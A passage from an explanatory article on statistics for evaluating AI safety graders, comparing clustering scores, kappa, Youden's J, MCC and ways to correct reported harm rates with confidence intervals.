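Dividing mutual information by the human labels' entropy also makes the score less sensitive to prevalence than NMI is. As prevalence rises from 1% to 50%, A's NMI rises from 0.16 to 0.50, but its new score rises only from 0.36 to 0.50. At 1% prevalence, most of A's flags are false alarms, so its labels have more than three times the entropy of the human ones, which inflates NMI's divisor. The new score still depends somewhat on prevalence, so it can't be used to compare graders tested on different sets.

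Symmetric scores do have a reasonable defence. *NMINE* (2026), which estimates NMI with neural networks, accepts that a symmetric divisor can change the ranking, but points out that the symmetric score measures how similar two labellings are, while the asymmetric one measures how much of a reference labelling the other labelling recovers. Jerdee and colleagues likewise allow that a symmetric score may be better when neither labelling is the truth. *clustering-mi*, the software by Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, computes both.

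This defence applies to two human annotators, or to two graders compared with each other. It is weaker when a team is choosing between graders, even if the team considers the human labels fallible, because every grader is compared with the same labels. Gagolewski (2024) similarly argues in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* that a score need not be symmetric when one grouping is a fixed reference. NMI also does not reward a grader for matching the human flag rate, as someone interested in similarity might want. When two graders have the same mutual information with the human labels and both flag less than half of the responses, NMI always gives a higher score to the one that flags fewer, even if the humans flagged more than either.

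### Tests on networks

The evidence that these faults can change a study's conclusions comes from community detection, the search for groups of closely linked nodes in a network. In a companion study, the same three researchers generated artificial networks with known communities, using 200 to 51,200 nodes and an average of 20 links per node. They varied the share of links between communities from 0.2, where the communities are easy to find, to 0.8, where they are very hard to find. They then ran six detection programs and scored the results with ordinary, adjusted and reduced mutual information, calculating each score once with a symmetric normaliser and once with an asymmetric one.

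They then compared the three best programs on each score. InfoMap won on all six scores for large networks with clear communities. On smaller networks, or ones with fainter communities, the winner depended on the score. Modularity maximisation with a setting that favours small communities mostly won on the usual NMI, while the standard version of the same method mostly won on the asymmetric reduced score. In many of these cases, the small-community setting produced far too many groups, which ordinary mutual information does not penalise. When the communities were too faint for any program to find, most of the scores turned negative, but the NMI for this version stayed positive, as if it had found structure.

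Correcting only NMI's divisor, by using the entropy of the true communities alone, made the measure favour the program with too many groups even more often. The symmetric divisor had partly offset the bias from leaving out the information needed to encode the contingency table, because extra groups raise a program's entropy and so lower its NMI. AMI and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar rankings, so the main lesson for people who compare clusterings is to use either one instead of plain NMI.

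*Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* also criticises the use of NMI for community detection, after comparing it with five other measures in 40 scenarios with different numbers of detected communities. It attributes the bias to the formula itself, whereas most earlier work blamed small samples. Newman and colleagues' derivation supports the small-sample explanation for the bias caused by omitting the table cost, at least when the number of groups is fixed, because the cost per item then shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The bias from a symmetric divisor does not shrink with sample size.

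None of these tests involved two-class graders. The detection programs chose how many groups to make, and the worst errors came from programs that made too many, which a grader with two labels can't do. The tests are therefore little help in estimating how often NMI would pick the wrong grader. The reason to use a different divisor is the arithmetic for A and B. With two labels and a reasonably large labelled set, a team can divide ordinary mutual information by the human labels' entropy without the problems this caused in the network tests.

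### The reversed grader

NMI, AMI and ARI have another property that matters more for graders than either of these faults: they ignore the names of the groups. Suppose a programmer misreads Grader A's output and takes "1" to mean harmless when it means harmful. Every verdict is now the wrong way round:

| Rare set | Grader A | A reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |
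| False alarms | 38 | 912 |
| Flag rate | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| NMI | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| AMI | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| ARI | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| MCC | 0.62 | −0.62 |

Reduced mutual information also stays the same when the labels are reversed, whichever divisor one uses. In the example of the message to a colleague, the colleague can see from the confusion table that the flags mostly mark harmless responses, so the reversed labels are as useful as the originals. Jerdee and colleagues calculate that the information needed to specify the names of q groups is the logarithm of the number of ways to order them. For two groups this is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it cancels out of the mutual information.

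People who publish a flag rate don't make that repair. With the reversed labels, they would report that 92.2% of responses were harmful when the true figure was 5%, and somebody would probably notice an error that large. The error would be harder to notice on the balanced set, where Grader A flags 42% of responses, its reversed version flags 58%, and the true figure is 50%. Kappa and MCC both turn negative there, at about −0.76 and −0.77. On the rare set, MCC is the clearer warning sign, because a kappa of −0.08 could be mistaken for the result of guessing.

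The same problem occurs when graders use more categories. If a grader labelled every case of fraud as self-harm and every case of self-harm as fraud, but matched the human raters on all other cases, its NMI, AMI and ARI would still be perfect.

Ignoring label names makes sense for clustering because, as Gagolewski notes, nobody can expect a program to guess the order of the reference labels. But a grader's instructions specify which label means harmful, so applying the right label is part of its task.

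### Where clustering measures suit safety work

Clustering measures are the right choice when a program creates its own categories of harm. If the program produced 40 unnamed groups and a safety team's policy listed 15 harms, kappa would be undefined, but AMI and ARI could compare the two groupings.

Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find for harms. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clustered scenarios to look for themes beyond its predefined harm categories, and chose the number of groups by silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated groups are. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) reports a silhouette score of 0.472 for six groups of benchmark prompts. Silhouette scores don't measure agreement with people, who might group the items differently. The closest case is *SoK* (2026), which compared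 33 discovered groups of attack records with 631 categories from a taxonomy and got an NMI of 0.609 and an AMI of 0.514. The AMI was lower because the categories held only about seven records each.

Some taxonomies don't need a clustering measure. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a model assigned named categories of harm to Reddit posts, and two researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts. Because the categories had names, the researchers could count how many labels were correct (89.2%). The standard versions of NMI, AMI and ARI would not have fit this data anyway, because they require each item to belong to exactly one group and a post could have several labels.

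When a clustering measure is needed, the choice depends partly on whether splitting a category counts as a mistake. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026), a machine-learning study that grouped images of clothing among other data, chose NMI over ARI because a program might reasonably divide shirts by sleeve length. ARI penalises such a split heavily because many pairs of shirts end up in different groups. Dividing fraud into romance scams and fake invoices should likewise incur only a light penalty. But plain NMI also penalises meaningless splits too lightly, a fault that AMI and reduced mutual information correct.

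An asymmetric score can show when one grouping is a finer version of the other. Suppose a program finds nine equal groups that fit exactly inside three equal categories. Knowing the group always reveals the category, so the mutual information divided by the categories' entropy is 1. Knowing the category only narrows the group down to three, so dividing by the groups' entropy instead gives 0.5. The symmetric NMI is 0.67, which doesn't show this difference, but a team that reported both directions would learn that the program had found subcategories. With small groups, the team should also subtract the information needed to specify the contingency table.

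Incident databases offer another good use. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected news reports of AI harms and grouped those about the same event. Nobody knows in advance how many incidents there are, and the groups don't need names. Their method finds up to 150 similar reports by full text and up to 150 more by event details, predicts whether each pair describes the same incident, and builds groups from the pairs. In their training data, most incidents had only a few reports, and even large ones rarely had more than 40 to 50.

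With so many small groups, the choice of score matters a great deal. Take an invented set of 1,000 reports covering 250 incidents, with four reports each, and three programs that group them badly:

| Program | NMI | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every report on its own | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits every incident into two groups of two | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Merges the incidents two by two | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

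A program that leaves every report in its own group gets an NMI of 0.89, which would rise to 1 if the mutual information were divided by the entropy of the true incidents. Its Rand index would be 0.997, because only 0.3% of all pairs of reports describe the same incident. Such pairs are rare, just as harmful cases are for graders, so correcting the Rand index for chance is essential.

AMI and ARI both score the program that merges incidents above the one that splits them, which may be the wrong ranking. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combined records from three incident databases, told its model to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge "erases an incident". The splitting program leaves 250 duplicates, while the merging program erases 125 incidents. Reduced mutual information can also rank a merge above a split. In a 19-item example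 from Jerdee and colleagues, the version that treats tables as equally likely gave a higher score to a program that had wrongly merged one true group with part of another than to one that had only split a group. Their adaptive encoding reversed that ranking.

A team that worries more about wrong merges than missed ones can report the two separately. The splitting program joins 500 pairs of reports, all correctly, but misses 1,000 of the 1,500 pairs that belong together. The merging program finds all 1,500, but 2,000 of the 3,500 pairs it joins are wrong.

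## The case for dropping the chance correction

Kappa, AC1 and the adjusted clustering measures all subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance. Collot and colleagues, who presented their paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, argue that this is unnecessary when a team already has the correct labels. Kappa measures how consistent two annotators are, and they can agree because both are guessing, so it makes sense to estimate how often their guesses would coincide. But a team choosing a grader wants to know how accurate it is, and a grader checked against correct labels is either right or wrong on each response.

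Collot and colleagues want a score that stays the same when the mix of classes changes (which kappa doesn't), doesn't depend on which class one calls positive, and reflects performance on both classes. Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, meets all three conditions:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the grader flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues use J for the theory but recommend publishing balanced accuracy, because readers are used to scores between 0 and 1 and standard software computes it.

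| Grader and set | J | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rare | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| B, rare | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| C, rare | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| A, balanced | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.870 |

J and balanced accuracy are the only scores in the table that are the same for Grader A on both sets, and the only ones that rank A above B on the rare set.

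J includes a very simple correction for chance. Random flagging gives an average balanced accuracy of 0.5, and using 0.5 as the expected value in the general correction formula turns balanced accuracy into J. Collot and colleagues therefore drop only the kind of chance term that varies with prevalence and flag rate. Some correction is necessary even when the labels are correct, since Grader C's raw agreement with the truth is 95%.

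Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman explain J with an exam in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (2021). Unprepared students copy some answers to yes-or-no questions from the professor's answer key and guess the rest. J equals the share they copy, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" and how often the students guess "yes". Grader A, with a J of 0.76, performs like a program that knows the true label of 76% of responses and flags one in six of the rest at random.

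### How a grader shrinks differences between models

The main argument for J concerns comparisons between models. Suppose a share x of a model's responses are harmful. The grader flags some of them correctly and also flags some of the harmless ones, so the rate it reports is:

reported rate = sensitivity × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x) = false-alarm rate + J × x

This is a straight line with slope J. When two models go through the same grader, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the comparison:

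reported difference = J × true difference

For example, suppose 5% of one model's responses are harmful and 8% of another's, a gap of 3 points. On average, Grader A reports 7.8% and 10.1%, a gap of 2.3 points. Grader B reports 4.0% and 5.9%, a gap of 1.9 points, and Grader C reports zero for both. Collot and colleagues conclude that a grader with a higher J gives a stronger signal and is the better choice for comparing models.

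Other researchers have adopted J because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) used it to rank every possible committee drawn from six model judges. A committee accepted a piece of database code only if all its members did.

### Two cases and a simulation

Collot and colleagues give two examples from their own work, one about safety violations and the other about whether responses followed a required format. Their graders, Judge A and Judge B, are unrelated to the invented Graders A and B.

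| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Raw agreement | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 | 0.32 | 0.847 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Violations, Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 | 0.41 | 0.895 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Format, Judge A | 50 | 150 | 20 | 780 | 0.71 | 0.830 | 0.37 | 0.225 |
| Format, Judge B | 40 | 160 | 0 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.33 | 0.200 |

In the safety case, 8.3% of the 1,000 responses were violations. Raw agreement, F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) are all higher for Judge B, while J is higher for Judge A. Raw agreement is especially unhelpful here, because a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.917, more than either judge. In the format case, where prevalence is 20%, raw agreement is again higher for Judge B, but J, F1 and macro-F1 are higher for Judge A.

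The only evidence that Judge A is better in either case is its higher J, because neither case tests how well the judges compare models. The paper still describes Judge A as the correct choice both times. The safety case also has only 83 violations, so the 95% confidence intervals for J are wide, at about 0.52 to 0.71 for Judge A and 0.38 to 0.60 for Judge B.

The simulation is better evidence because it measures success independently of J. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Collot and colleagues drew three judges and five models at random. Each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and each model's true violation rate anything from 1% to 50%. The judges labelled a sample of each model's responses, and the best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. Separately, the researchers used each score to pick a judge based on a simulated labelled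 set.

| Score | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

(The main text gives the sample sizes as 200 responses per model and 800 in the labelled set, but the appendix gives 2,000 for both.) Balanced accuracy also had the smallest average loss when the labelled set had few violations. The loss from using raw agreement was more than twice as large when violations made up 0.5% to 5% of that set as when the set was balanced. A larger labelled set helped every score, but the improvement mostly levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

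This is good evidence against raw agreement and F1, but little evidence about kappa or MCC, which the simulation didn't score. The simulated judges are also unlike real ones. Half of them do worse than chance, and only one in 20 has a specificity above 95%, whereas all eight graders that Wan and colleagues compared exceed that level. Collot and colleagues made violations rare in the labelled set, but the models' own violation rates still averaged about 25%. The simulation therefore hardly covers accurate graders applied to models that rarely commit violations, which is where J and MCC are most likely to disagree.

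### Signal and noise

J determines how large a difference the grader reports, but whether anyone can detect that difference also depends on random variation. Suppose a team grades n responses from each of two models. Their true harm rates are both close to x and differ by a small amount D, and the grader flags a share of about y from each. The reported difference averages J × D, and its standard error is √(2y(1 − y)/n). The usual test statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, is therefore about:

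J × D / √(2y(1 − y)/n)

A perfect grader would report the true rates, so its test statistic would be about:

D / √(2x(1 − x)/n)

Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the perfect grader's test statistic that the real grader retains:

J × √[x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))]

This expression is MCC, the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones. The covariance of the two sets of labels is J × x(1 − x), and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, √(x(1 − x)) and √(y(1 − y)), gives the same expression. Chicco and colleagues also derive this formula and point out that J and MCC can therefore rank two classifiers differently.

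Test statistics grow with the square root of the sample size, so a grader's labels on n responses are as useful for comparing two models as perfect labels on MCC² × n responses. At 5% prevalence, MCC² is 0.38 for Grader A and 0.49 for Grader B, so with 1,000 responses from each model, A does as well as a perfect grader with 380, and B as well as one with 490. B does better even though it reports a smaller difference between the models, because it flags fewer responses and its rates therefore vary less from sample to sample.

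In the example with harm rates of 5% and 8%, a team using a perfect grader on 1,000 responses per model would find a significant difference about 78% of the time. With Grader B, the team would find one about 50% of the time, and with Grader A about 43%. The gap widens when harm is rarer. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, and the team graded 2,000 responses per model, it would rank the models correctly about 93% of the time with B and about 86% with A.

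Which grader is better therefore depends on how common harm is in the benchmark:

| Prevalence in the benchmark | MCC² for A (J = 0.76) | MCC² for B (J = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 13% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Above about 13% prevalence, A's higher J outweighs its extra noise. Below that, false alarms make up so much of A's flag rate that B is more useful.

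The same calculation changes the assessment of real graders. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) published confusion tables for several models that looked for security problems in records of AI agents' actions. On a dataset called MCPHunt, DS-V4-Flash found 408 of 797 unsafe records but raised 737 false alarms, while Qwen3-Next found only 103 of 749 and raised 32 false alarms.

| Comparison | Grader | J | MCC | MCC² |
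|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | Judge A | 0.614 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| | Judge B | 0.491 | 0.423 | 0.18 |
| Response format | Judge A | 0.225 | 0.353 | 0.12 |
| | Judge B | 0.200 | 0.408 | 0.17 |
| TraceSafe | DS-V4-Flash | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| | Qwen3-Next | 0.208 | 0.334 | 0.11 |
| MCPHunt | DS-V4-Flash | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.05 |
| | Qwen3-Next | 0.126 | 0.268 | 0.07 |

The first grader in every pair has the higher J. In the safety case, which Collot and colleagues use to show that other scores pick the wrong judge, the two judges are almost equally good at detecting a difference between models. In the format case, Judge B is better at this. On MCPHunt, DS-V4-Flash has twice the J of Qwen3-Next but makes less use of the sample. Comparisons between these two models are approximate because they didn't return verdicts on exactly the same records, particularly on TraceSafe, where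 Qwen3-Next gave no verdict for 17% of the unsafe records.

Kappa is a less reliable guide to power than MCC. In the safety case, kappa is higher for Judge B (0.42 against 0.38), although the two judges are nearly tied on power. In the format case, it is slightly higher for Judge A (0.30 against 0.29), although Judge B is clearly better.

### The same result in genetics and medicine

Geneticists once had to choose between the equivalents of J and MCC. Studies looking for the gene variant behind a disease often test a nearby marker that people tend to inherit with the variant. The marker corresponds to the grader's flag, the variant to true harm, and patients and healthy people to the two models. *The Decay of Disease Association with Declining Linkage Disequilibrium* recounts that Kruglyak argued in 1999 for enlarging the sample by a factor equivalent to 1/J². Pritchard and Przeworski later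 derived 1/r², where r is the correlation between marker and variant.

Geneticists now use the later result. *Disease Model Distortion in Association Studies* (Vukcevic, Hechter and colleagues, 2011) calls it a well-known rule of thumb that a study using a marker needs N/r² people to match one that tests N people for the variant itself. *Disease-associated alleles in genome-wide association studies* gives r² as the squared difference between two conditional rates, multiplied by a ratio of variances. Substituting the grader's terms gives the formula for MCC².

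A clinical trial provides a numerical check. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, considered using a language model to read the records of 2,512 patients and find out whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with them. With perfect labels, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points between the two groups. With the model's 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity, the smallest difference it had the same chance of detecting was 7.6 points. MCC at the expected prevalence of 33.5% is 0.71, and dividing 5.4 by 0.71 gives 7.6. The trial can't show whether MCC is a better guide than J, because the model's flag rate was close to the prevalence, which made J nearly the same as MCC, at 0.72.

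MCC also affects whether a grader is worth using. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Their method estimates a judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from a small human-labelled set, then applies the judge to a much larger set. They prove exactly when this has more power than testing the small set alone, assuming both sets are reasonably large. The condition depends on J², the limit, the true failure rate and how much the judge's labels vary within each class.

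For a model just below the limit, the condition reduces to MCC² > 1/2. MCC² is the share of the variance in a judge's labels that comes from the difference between the classes, which contributes J² × x(1 − x). The rest comes from inconsistent labels within the classes, and the judge helps only if this part is smaller. With a 5% limit, Grader A (MCC² = 0.38) clearly fails and Grader B (MCC² = 0.49) narrowly fails, so a team would do better with the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues show that a safer model requires an even better judge.

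Collot and colleagues partly anticipate this in their limitations section. They say that statistical methods for removing a judge's bias save much labelling only if the judge's labels correlate highly with the true labels. For two-class labels, that correlation is MCC.

### What the calculation assumes

MCC is a guide to power only when it is calculated at the benchmark's prevalence, which may differ from the labelled set's. Grader A's MCC of 0.77 on the balanced set suggests an effective sample size of 59% of the actual one, but on a benchmark with 5% harmful responses the figure is 38%. A team should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on the labelled set and use them to calculate MCC at the prevalence it expects in the benchmark.

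For the same reason, MCC values from different labelled sets aren't comparable, unlike J values. Chicco and colleagues, who generally favour MCC, give an example. One classifier has 70% sensitivity and specificity and an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set. Another has 80% for both, but its MCC is only 0.3 because only 5% of the cases in its set are positive. The second would do better on either set, and its J is higher (0.6 against 0.4).

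The derivation also assumes that the two models' responses are independent samples. Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful response from any model. If r is the correlation between the two models' true labels on the same prompt, and the grader's errors are independent, the share of the sample that the grader keeps falls to:

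MCC² × (1 − r) / (1 − r × MCC²)

When r is 0.5, Grader A keeps 24% and Grader B keeps 33%. The ranking of two graders never changes, because the expression always increases with MCC².

A more serious assumption, which the slope result shares, is that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues warn that this can fail, for example when a grader favours responses from its own model family. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 5% of the time, but Grader A's false-alarm rate is 4% on the first and 5% on the second. Grader A would flag 7.8% of the first model's responses and 8.8% of the second's, and collecting more data would not remove this false difference.

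The results of Wan and colleagues suggest that such differences occur in practice. OpenAI Moderation has a J of about 0.23 on their labelled set, so it should have shrunk the true gap of 0.8 points between Llama-2 and Llama-3 to about 0.2. The gap it measured was 4.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

On a very large benchmark, random variation hardly matters and uneven error rates become the main problem. Even then, the grader with the higher J may not be the better choice. Its steeper slope makes true differences stand out more, but a grader with few false alarms may have less room for them to vary. If each grader's false-alarm rate differed by a tenth of its value between two models at 5% prevalence, the resulting bias would be equivalent to a true difference of 0.5 points for Grader A and 0.13 points for Grader B.

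### When every flag has a cost

Another objection to J is that it can be high when most flags are wrong, which matters when somebody acts on each flag. On the rare set, reviewers using Grader A must check 38 more responses than those using Grader B to find eight more harmful ones. If the system blocks flagged responses automatically, A blocks 38 harmless responses and B blocks 8. Precision reflects this difference directly (0.51 for A and 0.80 for B).

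*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember earlier tasks, provides a real example. Its judge looked for several kinds of violation in the same 855 cases:

| Violation | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 61 | 1 | 95 | 698 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Authorization | 55 | 9 | 26 | 765 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The two kinds of violation were about equally common. The judge scored slightly higher on J for confidentiality violations, although 61% of its flags for them were false alarms. The 95 false alarms barely lower J because it divides them by 793 harmless cases.

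Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC largely for this reason. MCC is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of passed items that are truly negative are all high, whereas a high J guarantees only three of the four. In their most extreme example, about one case in 1,000 is positive, and the classifier has 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its J is 0.94, but its MCC is 0.14 and only 2% of its positive results are correct. They add that the classifier is still far better than guessing, because a case that tests positive is about 19 times as likely to be truly positive as it was before the test, so the classifier could help decide who needs a second test. But a study comparing two groups would need about 54 times as many cases with this classifier as with a perfect one.

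The best reply to the objection is that a team should state how bad it considers each kind of error, because J and MCC both leave that choice implicit. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that J weights a miss (1 − prevalence) / prevalence times as heavily as a false alarm. On the rare set, each missed harmful response lowers J by 1/50 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/950, so a miss counts 19 times as much. The two errors count equally only when the classes are equally common, although Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

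J ranks Grader A above Grader B because it weights a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, and A becomes the better choice once that ratio passes 3.75. At 1% prevalence the ratio would be 99, though few teams would change their view of the two errors because a labelled set happened to contain fewer harmful responses. Smits objects only to using J by default. A health service screening for a rare disease, for example, may well want high sensitivity, because a false alarm leads only to a visit to the doctor.

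The alternative is to calculate the expected cost of a grader's mistakes:

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that one minus raw agreement and one minus balanced accuracy are both special cases of expected cost. Raw agreement gives the two errors equal costs, and balanced accuracy gives each error a cost inversely proportional to the size of its class. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification decisions and advises against both MCC and F-scores. If a team thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors on the rare set are equivalent to 138 false alarms and B's to 188, so the team should choose A. If it thinks a miss is only three times as bad, the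 totals are 68 and 62, and it should choose B.

Statistics can't set the ratio. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a recent guide to Youden's index, calls the choice of which diagnostic error matters more a clinical decision. A safety team that blocks responses has to make a similar decision about its users. But expected cost is the wrong measure for a team that only wants to detect differences between models, because how serious a mistake is doesn't determine how much noise it adds to the comparison. MCC is better for that purpose, even though *Good practices* advises against it.

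The hidden weights on misses and false alarms also affect where a team sets a grader's cutoff. Graders A and B could be the same judge with a lower and a higher cutoff. Collot and colleagues recommend the cutoff that maximises J, chosen on separate labelled data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen text for harm, used this rule to choose its standard cutoff. It evaluated the classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. On such a balanced set, the rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If the classifier then screened traffic in which 1% of the text was harmful, the same cutoff would be best only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

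Publishing the error rates separately lets readers decide how much weight to give each kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses, overall and for each checklist item, with confidence intervals. Collot and colleagues reply that two numbers may not give a ranking. That is true of Graders A and B, but a single score can rank them only because its formula already fixes those weights for the reader.

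The choice becomes harder with more than two classes. Balanced accuracy is then the share of examples the grader labels correctly in each class, averaged across classes, so a kind of harm with five examples counts as much as one with 500. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a few noisy labels in a rare class can make the score volatile, and suggest that some teams may prefer other weights. They also give a formula that converts balanced accuracy into the average J of the separate classes, but with three or more classes it holds in general only if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate for each class depends on the mix of the others, so the average J depends on prevalence.

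## The case for correcting the reported rate

Kappa, J and the other scores describe the grader, but someone who reads a published harm rate wants to know about the model. A team with human labels can use them to correct the rate and give an uncertainty interval for it. On this view, an agreement score is useful at most for detecting when the correction may be unreliable.

### Solving for the true rate

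The flag rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, with slope J, so a team that knows its grader's error rates can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. Grader A flags 7.8% of the rare set, with a false-alarm rate of 4% and a J of 0.76. The corrected rate is (0.078 − 0.04) / 0.76, or 5.0%, which equals the human raters' rate. The two rates must match here because the error rates come from the same 1,000 responses. The formula is useful on a benchmark without human labels. If A flagged 10% of the responses in one, the corrected rate would be 7.9%.

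*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this estimator for model judges and shows that the raw rate overstates the true rate whenever the true rate is below the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. For Grader A that threshold is 0.04 / 0.24, or 16.7%, so its raw rate is too high for almost any well-behaved model. To certify that a model's harm rate is below 5%, Feng and colleagues would use the same relationship in reverse, converting the 5% limit into a flag rate (7.8% for Grader A) and testing whether the observed flag rate is lower.

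When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If A's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, the same reported rate of 7.8% would be corrected to 3.7%. At 0.97 it would be corrected to 6.2%, and below 0.922 the corrected rate would be negative. In general, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected rate by about (1 − true rate) / J percentage points, which is 1.25 points for A.

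### Intervals when harmful labels are few

A's error rates are only estimates. It caught 40 of 50 harmful responses, and the textbook normal formula gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 0.69 to 0.91. Its specificity was estimated from 950 harmless responses, so the interval is much narrower, at 0.948 to 0.972. Even so, the uncertainty in specificity affects the corrected rate more at this prevalence. Moving sensitivity from the bottom to the top of its interval changes the corrected rate from 5.9% to 4.4%, while doing the same with specificity changes it from 3.4% to 6.5%.

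The shortage of harmful labels is a bigger problem when a team compares two models, because the false-alarm rate cancels and the corrected gap is just the reported gap divided by J. The interval for A's J is 0.65 to 0.87, and nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about sensitivity. If A's flag rates for two models differed by 2.3 points, the true gap could be from 2.6 to 3.5 points, before allowing for sampling error in those rates.

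The textbook formula is unreliable with small counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that its intervals suit benchmarks with thousands of items but understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred. The sample size for sensitivity is the 50 harmful responses, however many harmless ones the set contains. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that always stays between 0 and 1, gives 0.67 to 0.89.

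The choice of interval matters more when errors are very rare. The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* raised one false alarm in 88 safe responses. The textbook interval for its false-alarm rate runs from −1.1% to 3.3%, and the Wilson interval from 0.2% to 6.2%. Depending on where the true rate falls in the Wilson interval, a reported harm rate of 5.5% could correct to 6% or to less than zero.

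*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate to handle small counts, then combines the uncertainty from the labelled set and the benchmark. If A flagged 7.8% of 10,000 benchmark responses, this method would give an interval of 3.2% to 7.0% for the true rate.

Bootstrapping is more flexible. It draws new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the whole calculation on each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The labelled set and the benchmark need separate resampling, since both add uncertainty. But resampling can't produce grader mistakes that the data don't contain. If a grader caught all 50 harmful responses, every resample would give a sensitivity of exactly 1, whereas the Wilson interval would go down to 0.93.

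Benchmarks often include several responses to the same prompt, and these tend to be alike. *A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation* recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, which account for this similarity. The bootstrap equivalent is to resample whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each one together. If 1,000 responses come from 100 prompts, ten each, and the labels of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the responses carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. An interval that ignores this is only about half as wide as it should be.

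None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the human labels, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes as another layer of measurement error.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second way of correcting the rate doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientific data of many kinds, and it has three steps for a harm rate:

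1. Run the grader on the whole benchmark and note its flag rate.
2. Have people label a random sample of the benchmark, and subtract the human harm rate in that sample from the grader's flag rate there. The result is the grader's average error.
3. Subtract that error from the flag rate on the whole benchmark.

Suppose Grader A flags 9% of 10,000 responses, and a random 1,000 of them turn out exactly like the rare set, with 5% harmful and 7.8% flagged. A's average error is 2.8 points, so the estimate is 6.2%. The margin of error has one part for the labelled sample and one for the benchmark:

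1.96 × √(variance of the grader's error / number labelled + variance of its flags / number graded)

The method, known as PPI, assumes that the labelled sample resembles the benchmark and that nobody developed the grader on those same labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists both among the core assumptions. PPI makes no assumptions about how the grader makes its mistakes.

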